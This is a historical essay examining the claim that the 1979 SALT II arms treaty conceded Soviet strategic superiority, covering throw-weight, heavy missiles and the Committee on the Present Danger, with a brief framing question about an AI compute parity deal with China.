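# The charge that SALT II conceded Soviet strategic superiority, and whether it would apply to an AI compute parity deal with China

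## The treaty and what it limited

SALT II was a treaty that set equal numerical limits on the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. It was named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had produced a first set of agreements in 1972. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty needed the Senate's consent, but Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. By then, American opponents had long been arguing that the treaty made the United States the weaker power.

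An agreement that set equal limits on AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) for the United States and China would probably face the same accusation. How strong the accusation would be depends on how strong it was in 1979 and on what the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to count.

### The weapons

In these talks, a weapon was "strategic" if it could reach the other superpower's homeland. The treaty dealt mainly with three kinds. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project, defines the first, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), as a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Most ICBMs stood in silos, which were underground tubes hardened against blast. The second kind was the submarine-launched ballistic missile,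 and the third was the heavy bomber, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95.

ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers were not interchangeable, which is part of why counting them together caused so much trouble. The Congressional Research Service (1981) stressed that bombers operate very differently from ICBMs, and that ICBMs share few of the strengths or weaknesses of submarine missiles. In the 1970s ICBMs were the fastest and most accurate of the three, but their silos could not move, so an enemy knew where to aim. Submarines were very hard to find, but their missiles lacked the accuracy and explosive power to destroy a silo. Bombers took hours to arrive and had to get past air defences, but a president could call them back.

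The MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) complicated the count further. A MIRV is one of several warheads on a single missile, each of which can strike a separate target, so two countries with equal numbers of missiles may have very unequal numbers of warheads. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys, and gains nothing by the exchange. A missile with ten warheads could in principle destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

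The number and size of the warheads a missile can carry depend on its throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

The two countries had built different forces from these parts. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which American nuclear superiority had helped to make Moscow back down, the Soviet Union began a large build-up, above all of ICBMs. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, explains that Soviet missiles were very large to compensate for poor guidance, since a warhead that lands further from its target can still destroy it with a big enough explosion. The United States had better guidance and had MIRVs first, so it could use smaller missiles. Policy also played a part. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, told President Gerald Ford that Minuteman, the main American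 ICBM, carried small warheads as a signal that Washington did not mean to threaten Soviet silos.

### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

The first agreement on these weapons, known as the Interim Agreement, froze the two forces roughly as they stood. President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with a separate treaty restricting missile defences. The agreement was to last five years while negotiators worked on a better one.

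The Interim Agreement openly allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. According to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers at the date of signing and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Neither side could start building more. At sea, the United States could go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The totals therefore stayed at about 1,710 American missile launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet lead of about 38 per cent.

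The Nixon administration had two defences of this. One was that the United States was ahead in other things. It had more warheads, MIRVs and more accurate missiles. The agreement also left out heavy bombers and the American aircraft based near Soviet territory, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States had a significant advantage in both. The Pentagon history accepts this account and treats the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for the American technical lead.

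The other defence was that things would have been worse with no agreement. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the number of Soviet ICBMs rose by about 200 a year during the SALT I negotiations, from around 1,000 to around 1,500, while the United States had none under construction. William Van Cleave, a strategist who had served with the American delegation, objected in Senate testimony in July 1972 (republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022) that the administration was comparing the agreement with a guess about the next five years and ignoring how far the balance had already moved since the talks began. He was right that the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. But the administration's baseline is surely the right one for deciding whether to sign, because refusing would not have brought back the balance of 1969.

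Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who firmly supported large defence budgets, identified a more serious weakness in the first defence. "You cannot freeze technology," he argued, according to a *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The agreement fixed the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union led, but let both sides improve what they put in them, where the United States led. Soviet engineers could be expected to catch up on MIRVs and guidance in time, and the Soviet Union would then still have more launchers. His argument soon gained support when the Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, fifteen months after the signing.

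Jackson responded with an amendment to the joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In it, Congress asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to those allowed to the Soviet Union. Another clause, which the contemporary article *The Aftermath of SALT* summarises, stated that failure to reach a permanent agreement within five years could jeopardise the country's supreme interests. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*), and the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 on 25 September (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*). The resolution became Public Law 92-448 five days later. In it, the U.S. Congress (1972) also endorsed a passage on recognising each side's security interests "based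 on the principle of equality", taken from a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow.

The amendment did not settle what "levels" meant. Jackson's stated concern that summer was the number of launchers, and the *Sun* described his proposal as a goal of numerical equality. But a senator who cared more about throw-weight could read "levels" to include it, and in 1979 opponents of SALT II claimed that a treaty with equal numbers still failed Jackson's test.

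Legally this was only a request, but it carried weight because the next agreement would need much broader Senate support. Congress had approved the Interim Agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers. The next agreement was to be a treaty, which under the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 opponents can defeat it. According to the Pentagon history, senior officials saw Jackson as the key figure, and Nixon even let him choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, at the talks.

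### From Vladivostok to Vienna

After 1972, American negotiators needed a treaty with equal terms, but they had some difficulty saying what should be equal. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked his colleagues whether they meant an equal ability to strike first, an equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to destroy the other side's society. The same two forces can be equal by one of these measures and far from equal by another.

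The disagreement continued at a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August 1974, when Kissinger asked Schlesinger whether the United States could offer the Soviets an edge in total launchers in return for an American edge in launchers with MIRVs. "MIRV's are a lot of crap," Schlesinger replied. He thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles carrying them had neither the accuracy nor the throw-weight to threaten a silo. He wanted rough equality in throw-weight and did not think equal numbers of launchers were enough.

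Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an outline with equal limits for both sides when they met at Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East, in November 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* sets out the terms. Each side could have 2,400 strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. The outline banned new land-based ICBM launchers and put some limits on new types of weapon. The Soviet Union gave up the numerical lead that SALT I had allowed it. For the purposes of the ceiling, it also dropped its demand to count American forces in Europe that could strike Soviet territory. Firmage and Henry, two early commentators, listed this omission among the advantages for the United States and noted that the outline also left out British and French nuclear forces.

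The 2,400 ceiling lay between the sizes of the two forces as American officials had estimated them in late 1972, when they were considering equal totals. They put the existing American force at about 2,200 and the Soviet one at about 2,500. Kissinger thought a ceiling at the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate, but doubted that Congress would pay for the weapons to reach it. An equal ceiling permits both sides the same number of weapons, but their forces may stay unequal for years if one side is already near the limit and the other would have to persuade a reluctant legislature to build up to it.

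Turning the outline into a treaty took four and a half more years. The Carter administration first proposed much deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected as an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage, and the two sides then moved back towards limits somewhat below Vladivostok's. Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, described the emerging terms in closed hearings in November 1977, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations later released as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He told the senators that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 300 launchers and bombers, while American programmes could go forward as planned. The treaty would also add a separate limit, which Vladivostok had lacked, on ICBMs with MIRVs, the weapons that worried American planners most. Vance said he could not promise that the treaty would prevent the Soviets from eventually acquiring the means to attack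 the Minuteman silos.

### The ceilings

The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed contained four main limits, the same for both countries.

| What counted towards the limit | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| All ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400 on entry into force; 2,250 from 1 January 1981 |
| Ballistic missiles with MIRVs, plus heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km | 1,320 |
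| Ballistic missiles with MIRVs, on land, at sea or on aircraft | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |

Source: treaty text, American Presidency Project. For missiles on land and at sea, the unit was the launcher.

The limits were nested, and each side could choose its own mixture of weapons within them. A country that used its full allowance of 820 ICBMs with MIRVs could also have 380 submarine missiles with MIRVs, for a total of 1,200, and 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles (small pilotless jets that carry a warhead), for a total of 1,320. To add another such bomber, it would have to give up one missile with MIRVs. The remaining 930 places under the overall ceiling of 2,250 could go to missiles with single warheads or to bombers without long-range cruise missiles.

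The treaty did not cap the total number of warheads, but limited them indirectly by capping how many each missile could carry. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than its owner had already tested on it. The one new type of ICBM that each side could introduce could carry at most ten, and a submarine missile at most fourteen. Bombers could carry an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles each. To prevent arguments about what was inside a particular missile, the treaty counted every launcher of a given type as having MIRVs if that type had ever been used to test a missile with them.

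Some provisions used the same words for both countries but affected them differently. For example, neither side could convert light ICBM launchers into heavy ones, which left the Soviet Union with its 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and the United States with none. The treaty did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber as a heavy bomber. A protocol that would run only to the end of 1981 barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBMs and long-range cruise missiles based on land or at sea. The treaty itself would expire on 31 December 1985.

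Critics charged that SALT II left the United States in a weaker strategic position than the Soviet Union, or locked it into one. The American Security Council, a group advocating "peace through strength", publicised the charge in its 1979 film *The SALT Syndrome*, which television stations showed more than 500 times. The excerpt transcribed in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) includes the claim that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and one speaker's prediction that it will "concede superiority to the Russians". It also includes the defenders' reply that SALT II set equal ceilings for the first time and ended a numerical imbalance in Moscow's favour. That reply was correct about the overall ceilings, and the opponents knew the figures, so their complaint of inequality had to rest on some other measure.

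## Who said the treaty conceded superiority, and by what measure

Opponents could choose among several measures because each country led in some of them. The *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 1977) gave the Soviet Union the lead in strategic missiles and throw-weight, and the United States the lead in accuracy and warheads. The Soviet Union also had the higher overall total. *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (Barlow, 1979), a Heritage Foundation study that set the two sides' statements side by side, quotes Vance's remark that the final ceiling of 2,250 was below the Soviet total and above the American one.

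| Measure | Ahead in the late 1970s | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers together | Soviet Union | About 2,500, against fewer than 2,250 |
| Launchers for heavy missiles | Soviet Union | 308, against none |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union | The treaty left this lead in place |
| Warheads | United States | Both sides expected the lead to shrink |
| Accuracy | United States | Soviet guidance was improving |
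| Heavy bombers | United States | The treaty did not count the Soviet Backfire |

### Four standards

Whether all this added up to American inferiority depended on the standard. Officials and critics used four, and often slid from one to another.

Superiority meant a lead big enough to leave a country better off than its opponent after a war or a confrontation. Kissinger doubted that such a thing still existed. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he had asked. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped to negotiate SALT I and became the best-known opponent of SALT II, quoted the remark to attack it. In his 1974 article *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, Nitze argued that superiority was easy to recognise. The United States had clearly been superior from 1961 to 1963, he wrote, and the two countries had been in rough parity in 1969, 1972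 and 1974. In 1979 neither country was superior in this sense, since each could still have devastated the other after being attacked.

Strict parity means equality in one chosen quantity. American and Soviet forces in 1979 were unequal in every row of the table, but each side led in some rows. Officials usually used the term more loosely. The Department of Defense history defines strategic parity as both sides having large enough arsenals, even if the arsenals do not match.

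That comes close to sufficiency, a word Nixon had favoured, which means being able to retaliate hard enough to deter an attack, however many weapons the attacker has. The United States easily met this standard in 1979, with its submarines at sea and its bombers on alert. Nitze was not so sure that it would continue to. At a meeting with Carter in July 1976, he cited a study's estimate that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's Secretary of Defense, objected that this was a worst case and relied on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence. Even if the study was right, 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population was about 12 million people, and it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders would have found that loss tolerable.

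The official American standard, essential equivalence, lay between parity and sufficiency. It allowed each side to lead in some measures if the other's leads offset them. According to Rearden and Foulks in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1977-1980*, the Joint Chiefs took it to mean that neither side should gain an edge big enough to make it confident of disarming the other with a first strike. The forces of 1979 met this standard, though perhaps not for long. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, both testified to the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably overtake the United States in most measures of strategic power by the mid-1980s, with or without the treaty.

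### The Committee on the Present Danger

The most expert opposition came from the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group of former officials and other veterans of national security policy from both parties. Its records, catalogued in the Online Archive of California, list meetings from March 1976 and an official founding meeting on 19 October. It went public on 11 November, nine days after Carter's election, with the statement "Common Sense and the Common Danger".

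The Committee on the Present Danger took its name from an earlier group. According to the International Relations Center's critical profile, *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), leading figures of the eastern establishment formed the original committee in 1950 to win support for NSC-68, a secret government paper that called for a huge military build-up. Nitze had written NSC-68.

Two Democrats made much of the new Committee's case: Nitze supplied much of the technical argument, and Eugene Rostow, a former Under Secretary of State, much of the political one. In April 1975 Rostow had presented a statement for the Coalition for a Democratic Majority (1975), which urged liberal Democrats to support more defence spending. Nitze had also served in 1976 on Team B, an outside panel that reworked the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength.

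Personal disappointment may have intensified Nitze's campaign. He had hoped for a senior post under Carter, but Carter decided against him after the July 1976 meeting went badly. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, attributes part of his motivation to spite. But spite cannot explain the case itself, because he had set out most of it in 1974, when Carter was still governor of Georgia.

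The group was close to Senator Jackson's office. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, an earlier chapter of the same biography, describes the connections. Richard Perle, who worked for Jackson, had started in Washington in 1969 as an intern on a campaign for missile defence that Nitze helped to run. Jackson's chief foreign policy aide, Dorothy Fosdick, had worked for Nitze at the State Department. Nitze had also favoured Jackson for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1976.

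The Committee met about once a month in 1977 and soon had the administration's attention. In July Brown cited one of its papers to Carter when defending the decision to stop making Minuteman III missiles. On 4 August Carter met Nitze, Rostow and others at the White House. In his diary he called it an "unpleasant meeting" and wrote that they had insinuated that the country was "on the verge of catastrophe, inferior to the Soviets". Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Nitze again later that month. By May 1979, *Newsweek* was presenting Nitze and the former chief negotiator Paul Warnke as the leaders of the whole debate, in a pair of interviews titled *Two Views on SALT* (Lindsay, 1979).

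### Three versions of the charge

The charge that SALT II conceded Soviet superiority combined three accusations. The simplest was that the United States was already behind. A more serious one was that the treaty would make it fall behind. Some opponents also argued that, whatever the cause of American inferiority, signing an agreement that accepted it would make matters worse.

At the White House, Carter heard the claim that the United States was already behind. Nitze repeated it in his 1979 pamphlet *Is SALT II a Fair Deal for the United States?*, which Barlow quotes. Nitze warned that the treaty could make war more likely if it encouraged Americans to believe they were the stronger power when they were not. The argument holds only if, by 1979, the Soviet lead in missiles and throw-weight already mattered more than the American lead in warheads, accuracy and bombers.

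Nitze's own record counts against the premise about timing. In 1974 he wrote that any recent change in the balance was marginal. According to Vance's notes of the July 1976 meeting, all the advisers present, including Nitze, agreed that the two forces were roughly equivalent and disagreed only about where the trends would lead. Nitze spoke that day about the position ten years ahead. His pamphlet also relied mainly on trends. In it he predicted that the number of Soviet warheads would double between the beginning of 1978 and the end of 1985, while the American number would rise by half. At those rates, the Soviet force would draw level by the end of 1985 if it began with three-quarters as many warheads as the American one. This is a good reason to worry about 1985, but it also implies that the United States was still ahead in warheads when he was writing.

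General Edward Rowny argued that the treaty would cause the decline. The general Nixon had let Jackson choose, he had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks since 1973. He asked to retire in June 1979, and The Press' *General quits over S.A.L.T* (1979) called his departure an apparent blow to Carter's chances in the Senate. On 12 July he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty did not slow the Soviet build-up, and that the United States would therefore be unable, for the first time, to maintain essential equivalence or nuclear parity. He also thought it was not too late to negotiate a fairer treaty, because the Soviet Union needed SALT II more than the United States did.

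Rowny's conclusion does not follow. If the treaty did not slow the Soviet build-up, the same build-up would have happened without it. To blame the treaty for the decline, he also had to show that it held the United States back.

Nobody in the debate seems to have argued that the Soviet Union would build less without a treaty, but they disagreed about how much more it would build. Kaiser (1979), in *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*, reported Brown's estimates for 1985. With the treaty, the Soviet Union would have 9,500 nuclear weapons, 6,000 of them on missiles accurate enough to destroy American silos. Without it, the Soviet Union might have 13,000 to 18,000 weapons, with 10,000 on such missiles. George Seignious, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 ICBMs with MIRVs by 1985 if no treaty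 held it to 820. John Lehman, a critic who later became Ronald Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, thought it would probably stop at 900, because military spending already took so much of the Soviet economy. The administration had an interest in a high estimate and Lehman in a low one, but even by Lehman's estimate, the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with 80 fewer of these missiles.

Senator Gary Hart, who supported the treaty, challenged its critics on the Armed Services Committee to name an American programme that it prohibited, and Kaiser reported that they declined. Lehman, however, pointed to cruise missiles. He objected to the protocol's ban on basing long-range ones on land or at sea, and thought that the limits on those carried by aircraft would leave the B-52 force too weak to get through Soviet defences. But the ban would lapse at the end of 1981, and when NATO decided later in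 1979 to put new missiles in Europe, it planned none before 1983. The United States could also have more bombers with cruise missiles if it had fewer missiles with MIRVs. These constraints were real, but they seem too small to explain a loss of essential equivalence.

The opponents had a better argument about complacency. Nitze told Vance in June 1979 that the public would believe the treaty had slowed the arms race, and that Congress would then refuse to pay for new weapons. One speaker in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's excerpt from *The SALT Syndrome* claimed that this had happened after SALT I. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs said in the film that he had supported SALT I because Nixon was firmly committed to modernising American forces. Another speaker complained that every programme promised in return had since been cancelled, delayed or stretched out.

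In the summer of 1979, however, the treaty debate created pressure for higher defence spending. Senator Sam Nunn said he could not vote for the treaty without a firm commitment to more spending, and by early August the White House was considering a supplementary request. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* judged that ratification would almost certainly require an American arms build-up. But the administration still needed votes then. Nitze feared what Congress would do after the treaty was approved, which the hearings could not test.

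The remaining version of the charge was that the treaty would ratify American inferiority, whether or not it changed the balance. Nitze had asked in 1974, "Is inferiority more tolerable in the absence of agreement than if ratified by agreement?" According to the Department of Defense history, the Office of the Secretary of Defense shared this concern with the treaty's opponents, and held throughout the negotiations that SALT must not become a way of codifying American inferiority. The speaker in *The SALT Syndrome* who predicted that SALT II would concede superiority also said the treaty would "codify" the current American position.

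In an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny gave one reason why signing the treaty would matter even if the missiles were the same either way. He said its provisions would set precedents from which the United States could not recover. A country that is behind can treat the gap as temporary and try to close it, but once it has signed, the other side will treat the gap as the agreed starting point for the next negotiation. On 11 July, the day before Rowny testified, the Joint Chiefs had called the treaty "a modest but useful contribution to our national interests". Rowny's answer to this sort of praise was that a modest step is no use to someone crossing a chasm, who cannot take two steps in succession.

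Rowny also distrusted the way Soviet negotiators treated concessions. He told WGBH, the Boston public television station, that he had once proposed splitting a six-part problem, with each side conceding three parts. When the Americans named their three, the Soviet delegation accepted them and got up to leave. The following week he asked the Soviet side to go first, and his counterpart asked whether he took them for idiots.

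This form of the charge is the hardest to rebut, because Brown's forecasts do not address it. A treaty could reduce the number of Soviet warheads in 1985 and still set a bad precedent. Rearden and Foulks come close to accepting this point, judging that the treaty may not have unduly harmed the existing balance but that it set an unfortunate precedent for later agreements.

Still, Rowny overstated how permanent a precedent would be. SALT II was to expire at the end of 1985, and the next strategic arms treaty, START, signed in 1991, required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missile force. If Brown's estimates were even roughly right, refusing to sign SALT II to avoid the precedent would have left the United States facing several thousand more Soviet warheads.

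When Jackson told Brown on 23 July that the treaty failed the test of the 1972 amendment, Brown denied that there was any inferiority to ratify. He said that each side had kept some advantages and that they balanced out, setting the Soviet heavy missiles and the Backfire against the American nuclear weapons based in Europe. Jackson replied that a team of giants and a team of dwarfs might have the same number of players but would hardly be equal. Brown said they would be if the dwarfs were just as strong, agile and able. Both men could be right about the same two forces, because Jackson wanted parity in throw-weight while Brown was defending essential equivalence.

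### Whether looking weaker costs influence

The opponents also argued that a country loses influence if other governments believe it is weaker, even if no war comes. Nitze had predicted in 1974 that a marked shift in the nuclear balance would make third countries more accommodating to Soviet views and encourage some of them to acquire nuclear weapons. He later wrote that the Soviets saw the nuclear balance as the fulcrum on which every other lever of influence rested.

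Some of the treaty's supporters shared the worry, including the Joint Chiefs, who feared that strategic inferiority would invite the Soviet Union to try political blackmail. The dispute was over how large a gap had to be before anyone acted on it. In August 1977 Nitze told Brown that a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans was distinctly different from one with the figures reversed, and that American actions would differ accordingly. Brown saw little difference between two catastrophes on that scale, and thought the estimates far too uncertain to guide anyone's decisions.

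Nitze cited the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Middle East war of 1973. These cases are a fair test because he had himself judged the strategic balance at the time of each. He considered the United States clearly superior in 1961 and 1962, and in rough parity with the Soviet Union in 1973.

Cuba fits his theory well, since the Soviet Union was inferior and withdrew its missiles. But the nuclear balance may not have been the reason, since the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around the island. Berlin, where the United States had a mixed result, fits badly. East Germany, with Soviet backing, built the Wall in August 1961, and American superiority neither prevented it nor got it removed. The United States no longer had superiority in October 1973, when Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to the Middle East. It put its forces on alert,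 and no Soviet troops went.

The Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev provoked the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba when it was the weaker power, which also counts against the theory that inferiority makes leaders cautious. Nitze could fairly answer that none of these cases shows how the United States would behave if it fell behind, because it had never yet been behind, but that would also mean the cases don't support his prediction.

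The opponents' more recent evidence came from Africa and the Middle East. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Nitze linked Soviet activity in Ethiopia, Somalia and Yemen to the growth of the Soviet nuclear force, which he thought Moscow saw as a kind of guarantee. Rostow argued that the years since SALT I had been the most turbulent and dangerous of the Cold War, an odd claim given that the Berlin and Cuban crises came earlier. The Soviet record in the 1970s was also mixed. Moscow gained Ethiopia, but its growing nuclear arsenal did not enable it to keep Somalia, which expelled its Soviet advisers in 1977, or Egypt, which made peace with Israel in 1979 under American sponsorship.

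Nitze thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 confirmed everything he had been saying. But the Soviet Union had already shown it was willing to use force in countries on its border when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, before it had built most of the missiles that alarmed him and well before anyone could call it the superior nuclear power.

Kissinger made a more careful case to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 August 1979. He argued that, over the years, the American ability to threaten Soviet land-based nuclear forces had made up for Soviet strength in regions close to the Soviet Union. As those nuclear forces became harder to destroy, he said, the American deterrent would do less to protect allies, and Soviet conventional power would count for more. This is plausible even if the United States was not inferior. But Kissinger was describing the loss of American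 superiority, which no treaty with equal terms could have restored. Seignious drew the opposite conclusion about policy, asking whether the United States would be better able to meet a Soviet challenge in Africa or Asia if the lack of a treaty forced it to spend even more on nuclear forces instead of conventional ones. Brown estimated that having no treaty would cost an extra $10 billion to $30 billion over five years.

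The reactions of allies and other countries are a more direct test. In testimony printed in the Journal of Civil Defense (1978), Rostow repeated a warning from the Committee's 1976 statement that America's alliances would weaken and its rapprochement with China could be reversed. Instead, China established full diplomatic relations with the United States in January 1979. The allies publicly endorsed the treaty, but this is weaker evidence than the administration made it sound. Laurence Martin, a British strategist whom Barlow quotes, observed that the British and Germans typically adapted to the American view to preserve allied solidarity, whatever they thought of the policy.

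NATO's decision in December 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe suggests that allied governments were worried about Soviet nuclear strength, as Nitze had predicted. But he had expected them to accommodate Moscow, and they instead moved closer to the United States and strengthened their defences.

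## Heavy missiles and throw-weight

SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for heavy missiles and allowed the United States none. In practice the heavy missile was the SS-18, the largest ICBM in either force, which could carry ten warheads.

If all 308 SS-18s carried ten warheads, they would have 3,080 between them. That was a maximum, because one version of the missile carried a single large warhead. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, so a full force of SS-18s could aim two warheads at every American silo and have 972 left. The Soviet Union would still have its submarines, its bombers and the other 512 ICBMs with MIRVs that the treaty allowed. Whether the warheads could have destroyed the silos is a separate question, but the size of this force helps explain why it worried critics more than any other. At full strength it would supply about half of the 6,000 warheads on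 silo-destroying missiles that Brown expected the Soviet Union to have in 1985 under the treaty.

### Where the 308 came from

The treaty contained no separate ceiling for heavy missiles. The Soviet advantage came from rules that applied equally to both countries. The text published by the American Presidency Project defines an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM of either side. The agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) define launch-weight as the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch.

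Neither side could build more fixed ICBM launchers, or convert light launchers or launchers for older ICBMs deployed before 1964 into heavy ones. The older types included the American Titan II, a large missile nearing the end of its service. The treaty also banned heavy missiles on mobile launchers and submarines, and the one new type of ICBM allowed to each side had to be light. A country with heavy launchers could therefore keep them and modernise the missiles inside, but a country without any could not legally acquire them.

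Most of this came from SALT I. The National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* includes the same ban on converting light and older launchers. The Soviet heavy missile in 1972 was the SS-9, the only Soviet missile then able to threaten Minuteman silos. The SS-18 replaced it.

American officials understood the problem early. The Department of Defense history describes negotiating instructions from May 1973 that would have limited the Soviet Union to 313 heavy missiles, as Washington then counted them, and given the United States no equivalent right. The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs objected. They wanted each side to have the right to 313, and they wanted a ban on MIRVs for Soviet heavy missiles. Kissinger thought the Soviets would never accept the MIRV ban, because the United States had almost finished putting MIRVs on its own Minuteman IIIs.

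Before the Vladivostok summit in 1974, Kissinger suggested a limit of 180 new heavy missiles. The agreed outline had no such limit and did not restrict throw-weight, so the Soviet heavy force stayed as it was.

The United States made one gain after Vladivostok, on the definition of a light missile. Soviet negotiators wanted to define it by launch-weight alone, with their new SS-19 as the upper limit. Schlesinger warned Ford that, with better propellants, a missile of that size could have a throw-weight of 12,000 pounds. The Soviet Union could then have deployed large numbers of missiles that were effectively heavy but counted as light. An American negotiating paper of November 1975 still listed the definition as unresolved, but the final treaty used both launch-weight and throw-weight, as Schlesinger had wanted. Ford later said that in exchange he had accepted a ban on long-range cruise missiles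 on aircraft other than heavy bombers.

In March 1977 the Carter administration tried to reduce the Soviet heavy missile force. Vance proposed in Moscow to cut it from 308 to 150, and the Soviet leaders refused. In his interview with WGBH, Nitze said he had agreed with that goal but not with the condition that the United States stop adding to its strategic forces or improving them. He thought this would have left Soviet silos permanently safe while the danger to American ones kept growing. His objection shows that the number of heavy missiles was only part of the bargain. SALT II left the Soviet Union with twice as many as Vance had proposed, but it also left the United States free to build the MX, a new ICBM accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos.

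### Why critics counted throw-weight

An SS-18 and a Minuteman III each count as one launcher, but Schlesinger told the National Security Council in 1974 that the SS-18 had about eight times the throw-weight. By that estimate, 308 SS-18s alone would have had about 4.5 times the throw-weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs that were to make up the entire American force of ICBMs with MIRVs. An official paper from the same period put the combined throw-weight of those 550 missiles at 1.3 million pounds, which implies about 5.8 million for the SS-18s.

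Critics cared about throw-weight because it indicated how much a country could improve its missile force. A country can design smaller warheads and better guidance within a few years and fit them to missiles it already has, but the size of the missiles limits what these improvements can achieve. Until the Soviet Union had MIRVs, it could not use its extra throw-weight to carry large numbers of separately aimed warheads. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the START negotiations that followed SALT, American officials argued in February 1974 that a previously "strategically meaningless" advantage could give the Soviet Union new options for attacking American weapons if the two sides did not limit ICBMs with MIRVs.

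Nitze made the argument to a wider public in a 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente". In the 1979 pamphlet that Barlow quotes, Nitze presented his forecast for warhead numbers alongside two other measures of nuclear power over the same eight years.

| Measure | Soviet growth | American growth | Resulting change in the Soviet-to-American ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
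| Number of warheads | Doubles | Up by half | Up by a third |
| Area the weapons could destroy | Up by half | Up by a quarter | Up by a fifth |
| Ability to destroy hardened targets such as silos | Tenfold | Fourfold | 2.5 times as high |

The last column is derived from Nitze's figures. He compared rates of growth, so the table does not show which side would be ahead in 1985. His American figure for silos assumed that the cruise missile, still in development, would perform as well as its designers hoped.

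These projections give throw-weight less support than Nitze's argument required. Of the three measures, the area a force can destroy changes least, yet it is probably the closest to throw-weight because it depends on the number and size of the warheads. The ability to destroy silos changes most, and it depends much more on accuracy. By a standard rule of thumb, a warhead that lands twice as close to a silo needs only an eighth of the explosive power to do the same damage.

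Officials in Schlesinger's own department had seen this in 1972. They argued that good enough guidance would eventually remove the need for large warheads, and therefore for large throw-weights. But if Soviet guidance improved that much, the Soviet Union could divide its throw-weight among many more warheads, each still powerful enough to destroy its target. The long-term danger was therefore a much larger number of accurate warheads, and limiting throw-weight was only one way to prevent it.

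### The replies

The treaty's defenders answered that the United States had no heavy missiles because it had chosen to build small, accurate ones. Good evidence supports this. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, wanted to reach equal throw-weight in 1972 by reducing the Soviet force, not by building very large American missiles. Nitze himself told WGBH that the Joint Chiefs did not want a missile as heavy as the Soviet ones.

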